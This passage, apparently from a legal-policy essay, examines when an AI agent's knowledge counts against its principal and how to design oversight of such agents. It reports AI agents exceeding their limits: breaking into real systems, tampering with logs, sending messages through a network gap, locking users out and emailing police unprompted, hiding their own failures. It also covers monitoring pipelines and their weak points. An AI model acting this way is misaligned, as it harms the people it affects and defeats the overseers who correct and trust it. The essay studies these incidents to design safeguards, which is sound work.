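Two parts of Diamantis's theory conflict when the facts are scattered among the three copies. If the copies stand in for three employees, parity leaves a court with the disagreement between Bownes and Tatel over whether to add up what employees know. If the company's mind includes its servers, the company knows all three facts. The reasonable-system rule avoids this problem because it doesn't require a court to add up what separate agents know.

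When an agent conceals what it knows, full imputation requires a court to work out why the agent lied. Under the reasonable-system rule, the court ignores motive and asks whether an ordinary check, such as having someone else read the title documents, would have exposed the lie. Maisie loses if the lien was so obscure that only an unusually thorough agent would have found it.

Full imputation and the reasonable-system rule differ most in the break-in case. Under full imputation, Isabella is deemed to know of the lien however her agent learned of it. Under the reasonable-system rule, she takes the land free of the lien, because Maisie never recorded it and a reasonable system would not have broken into Henry's email. That result is hard to justify when Isabella's agent had read the letter. In the incentive calculation, the reasonable-system rule supplemented imputation, and combining them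 here would restore Maisie's claim.

Liability without knowledge fits both lien cases badly. Unrecorded liens would bind every buyer, including those with no way to discover them, and lenders would have little reason to record their liens. A scooter maker can insure against injuries and include the cost in its prices, but Maisie and Isabella are disputing a right in land, and it is sensible to decide between them by what Isabella knew.

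### Compensation, deadlines and punishment

Deeming a principal to know something is easiest to defend when a loss has happened and the only question is who should bear it. But some civil claims can also lead to punishment. It seems fair for the bridge contractor to repay money it was never owed, even if it could not have detected the fraud. Making it pay three times as much, plus penalties, would punish the honest mistakes that Tatel wanted to protect.

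Regulatory duties need a starting time as well as a responsible person. For the hospital's data breach, the human-awareness rule starts the time limit when the analyst reads the log, full imputation starts it when the log entry is made, and the reasonable-system rule starts it when a properly designed alert would have reached someone. Liability without knowledge makes little sense here, because the deadline could pass before anyone or anything had detected the breach.

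A regulator can sometimes bring a case without relying on what the AI agents knew. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. Employees could have known that safeguards were inadequate without knowing about any particular break-in. If the state can prove that they knew this, it won't need to impute anything the agents discovered to OpenAI.

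Deemed knowledge is hardest to defend in criminal law. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) imagine a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. The agent starts sending the government inflated bills. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but the defendant must have acted "knowingly and willfully", and no person at the hospital did.

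Full imputation would at least treat the hospital as knowing that the bills were false. Peterson and Nolette argue that constitutional due process generally prevents courts from punishing individuals through imputation without some personal blame. That argument is strongest when someone could go to prison and weaker for companies, which can only be fined and are already liable for crimes their managers forbade, as Hilton was. But Hilton's case involved a human purchasing agent who intended the threat, whereas nobody at this hospital intended to cheat.

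Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's intent in civil cases, but not to establish criminal guilt. They would prosecute people who recklessly release dangerous systems and would consider new offences of creating unjustifiable risks, while keeping criminal law as a backstop. Legislatures could also require only negligence, or no guilty state of mind at all. Peterson and Nolette note that federal food and drug law already lets company officers be convicted without a guilty state of mind, but only of misdemeanours.

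Even full imputation would not always be enough for a prosecutor to prove knowledge. In Peterson and Nolette's other example, a trading firm's AI agent has learned American law from a version written before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned "spoofing" (placing orders one intends to cancel). The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it often. Full imputation would treat the firm as knowing that the orders were not genuine. But if the offence also required the firm to know that it was breaking the law, the prosecution would still fail, because the agent didn't know that either.

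## How should oversight be designed if an AI agent's knowledge may count against its principal?

A company that uses AI agents can't know which of the four rules a court will apply, but it can decide what happens after an agent finds a problem. Take the scooter maker that runs its own purchasing agent. At 14:00 on a Tuesday, the agent is about to order 5,000 battery packs when it reads in a test report that the packs can catch fire if charged in the cold.

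### What the agent reports, and to whom

The agent should hold the order before it does anything else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews an AI system's actions afterwards from measures that block an action in advance. Blocking suits a purchase because a few hours' delay does little harm and the company will have to answer for what it knew when it sold the scooters.

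The agent should quote the passage about fires in its report, and state where and when it found the passage and what it has done since. AI agents sometimes invent facts, but a reader can check a quoted passage in a minute. The passage also shows what was in the agent's context, which is the best evidence of what the agent knew. A vague note such as "possible quality issue, see attachment" would put the human reader in the position of Dora, the estate agent who saw sawdust and didn't look for termites.

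The company also has to tell the agent which facts to report. A sensible list would include dangers to people, other people's claims on property the company is buying, suspected crimes, and the agent's own failures and breaches of its instructions. This roughly follows the legal test of whether a fact is material to the agent's duties. Reports of the agent's own failures are the hardest to get, because the agent has an incentive to keep quiet, as Bernard did to protect his commission. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The scooter maker can't retrain the model, but it can avoid judging the agent only by how many orders it completes.

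The report should go to someone responsible for product safety, not to a buyer whose bonus depends on the batteries arriving. Once that person reads it, the company has actual knowledge.

How quickly an agent's information must reach a person depends on the harm a delay could cause. A fire risk justifies a phone call at night, while news of a lien can usually wait until morning if the sale hasn't closed. Covering one desk at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 35. An on-call rota is much cheaper, and for most companies it would be enough to avoid missing a 24-hour legal deadline over a weekend.

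### How many alerts can people read?

Suppose that documents revealing ten real dangers pass through the agent each year. The company has one reviewer, who works 1,600 hours a year and needs 15 minutes for each alert, so she can read 6,400 alerts. She recognises every real danger she reads about. The company can choose between three thresholds for reporting:

| Threshold | Real dangers flagged | False alarms | Hours needed to read every alert | Real dangers the reviewer finds |
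|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 20,000 | 5,002 | About 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 2,000 | 502 | 8 |
| High | 5 | 100 | 26 | 5 |

The low threshold flags the most dangers, but the reviewer finds the fewest because she reaches only a third of the alerts. The low threshold is also the worst choice legally, because under full imputation the company would be deemed to know of nine dangers, six of which nobody there had read about.

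With enough reviewers, the low threshold would find one more danger a year than the middle one. The extra 4,500 hours would cost about $270,000 at $60 an hour. That is worth paying to catch a danger that could cost its victims $10 million, but not to catch a batch of scratched casings. So the company should set a lower threshold for fires than for cosmetic faults, and record how it chose both. If a court later asks whether the system was reasonable, the company will find it easier to defend a threshold based on the reviewer's hours than one chosen so that it would hear about fewer problems.

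Software can do much of the first reading. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which low-compute detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, and the system pages staff about likely breaches of a critical security boundary. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors.

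Anthropic used a similar method to search its old records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. People would have needed about 770,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each.

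The drawback is that each stage can discard real dangers, which the people at the end then never see. If the first stage keeps 95% of real dangers and the second keeps 90% of those, about one in seven is lost before anyone looks. Staff can check for this with little effort by reading a small random sample of the discarded alerts.

### A channel that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty

None of this helps if the agent withholds what it learns. The scooter maker needs a second source of information, such as a separate program that gets the same documents directly from the company's systems and compares them with the agent's reports. The agent must not be able to alter the records this program uses. METR and Redwood Research found that agents tried to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face incident.

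If the agent fails to report 10% of dangers and the checking program misses 20% of those, 2% of all dangers go unreported. But the two may make the same mistakes, particularly if they use the same underlying model. If the checker therefore misses half of the dangers the agent leaves out, 5% go unreported. A checker built on a different model, or a person who reads a sample of the original documents, costs more but is less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

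The second channel also affects how a court would treat concealment. If the agent was the company's only source of information, the company may face the argument that the agent was its sole representative. A company that ran an independent check has a better claim that the agent deceived it despite reasonable care. One drawback is less privacy, because the checker reads everything the agent reads, including employees' emails. The company can reduce this problem by showing reviewers only the flagged passages and hiding names until someone needs them.

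OpenAI's main independent check is software that reads its models' reasoning traces. OpenAI had such monitors before July 2026 but wasn't running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says the monitors it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

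OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the later arrangements. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while it trains and tests a model. Once employees use the model for real work and it has access to the internet and the company's source code, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, but still monitors everything it does. OpenAI also tests how easy each model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch.

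A monitor that reports nothing may be working well or badly. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

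The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, so there is little reason to think its influence made the verdict harsher. OpenAI's monitoring has weaknesses too, and METR found several new vulnerabilities in it during a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

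The scooter maker can test its own channel by planting invented defects in supplier documents and counting how many reach the safety officer. If it plants 30 and all of them arrive, the company can be 95% confident that the channel misses fewer than about 10% of similar defects. Thirty tests take a few days and give a court better evidence than the supplier's sales material. The tests are less informative if the agent can tell that the documents are fake.

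### Who may dismiss a warning?

The safety officer may think the battery report is wrong or out of date, so someone must have the power to dismiss it. OpenAI's experience shows that the default response matters a great deal. In June 2026, its on-call staff let the hacking test continue. Under the rules in OpenAI's technical report, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

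An incident on 20 September suggests that deciding to act can still take longer than detecting a problem. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. It hardly matters whether OpenAI knew when the software detected the incident or when the employee began to look at it, because either way the company knew for most of that time and hadn't yet acted. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't speed up the decision to give the order.

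A 30-minute limit would be excessive for most purchasing decisions. For the batteries, the company could keep the order on hold until the safety officer confirms the danger or dismisses it in writing, with the agreement of a second person from outside the purchasing department. The company would spend perhaps an hour of staff time and bear the cost of any production delay.

The written reason matters because liability under some laws depends on a company's state of mind. If the officer wrote that the supplier had since changed the cells and a laboratory had retested them, and she was mistaken, the company was probably careless at worst. If she dismissed the alert without opening it, an injured rider has a much better argument for recklessness. A signed record also shows who made the decision, a point that OpenAI and the families from Tumbler Ridge still dispute.

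Employees who disagree with a disclosure decision need a way to appeal it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a process in which any OpenAI employee may propose an incident for public disclosure. The company aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. That is little use if senior leaders made the decision, so a company should also let staff appeal to a committee of its board. Directors already have a duty to set up ways of hearing about serious problems.

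### What record remains?

In August 2026, Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents, which had happened in January. Its original search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones. Staff came across them while assembling material for METR. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it might never have found the incident. Once the rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months.

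Storing agents' logs is cheap. If 1,000 agents each produce two megabytes of text a day, a year's logs take up about 730 gigabytes, which costs around $15 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Privacy and litigation are larger burdens. Old logs contain customers' and employees' personal data, which the GDPR forbids companies to keep for longer than they need. In a lawsuit, lawyers may also have to search everything the company kept.

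The scooter maker could keep complete logs for a year and then delete the routine ones. It would keep the battery warning, the passage behind it and the decision on it for as long as anyone could sue over the scooters. The company should fix a deletion schedule in advance, based on the age and type of each record, and nobody should be able to delete an embarrassing finding early. The company must also stop deleting relevant records when it reasonably expects a lawsuit.

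These records show what the agent knew and when, including whether it still retained the report when it placed the order. They may help the rider or the company. If the company routinely deletes its agents' findings after a day, a court will have to decide without them and may not give the company the benefit of the doubt.

In the purchasing service that customers A and B share, separate memories keep A's test report confidential but also keep B from learning that its riders are in danger. The service could ask every customer to agree in advance to let it warn other buyers of the same part if the customer's agent finds a danger to life. The warning would identify the part and the danger but not the customer or the laboratory. A small safety team would approve each warning and would be barred from using the customer's information for anything else.

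A loses some secrecy, because competitors in a small market may guess who tested the batteries, but it gets warnings from other customers in return. The agreement also removes the confidentiality exception, so B can be deemed to know of the defect as soon as the service does. The service should therefore give B the warning it asked permission to give.

### Should an agent ever report to outsiders?

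Suppose the safety officer dismisses the warning for no good reason, her managers support her, and the scooters go on sale. The agent has an email account and could write to the regulator.

In tests, some models have reported their users' wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes scenarios in which the model had command-line access, was told to take initiative and found serious wrongdoing by its users. It often acted boldly, sometimes locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, published that November, Agrawal and colleagues found that the rate of whistleblowing varied widely between model families. Prompting an agent to act morally raised the rate, while giving it more tools and a detailed workflow lowered it. So whether an agent contacts the authorities depends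 partly on how its principal has set it up.

There is a reasonable argument for letting an AI agent report its principal's wrongdoing to a regulator. The Restatement (Second) of Agency allowed human agents to reveal confidential information about a principal's crimes, and an internal report is of little use when the people who receive it are the wrongdoers. A company can also delete its own logs more easily than a report that a regulator holds.

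The main objection to letting an agent report outside the company is that it will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm inside a company wastes a reviewer's time, but a false accusation to the police can ruin someone before anyone checks it. An agent that handles millions of tasks will make many false accusations even if it is rarely wrong, and a competitor could provoke one by planting a fake test report. Agents are also unreliable judges of whether a situation is real. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Those tests involved hacking rather than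 reporting crimes, but they are a reason to be cautious about letting an agent choose whom to contact outside the company.

Developers have mostly decided against letting AI models blow the whistle without authorisation. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to rule this out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society hasn't prepared for AI whistleblowing. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt for itself.

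That seems right for reports nobody has authorised, but a principal can authorise some in advance. The scooter maker could have its system send the regulator a prepared notice if nobody has confirmed or dismissed a fire warning within 12 hours. The notice would then be the company's own act, and the company wouldn't miss a deadline because a manager was asleep. Some notices would be wrong, so the company should reserve them for dangers to life. This arrangement also wouldn't stop a manager from dishonestly dismissing a warning.

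Oversight requires someone outside the company's control to see the records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving employee-like access to outside evaluators such as METR, whose job would include reporting incidents. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, because a company is most likely to withdraw access when the news is worst. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not have that problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, says the state will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

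A small scooter maker will have no embedded evaluators and perhaps no independent directors. If its owner reads the warning and ignores it, the agent has nobody else in the company to tell. The most useful thing the system can do then is preserve the report, and a record of when the owner opened it, where the owner can't delete them.
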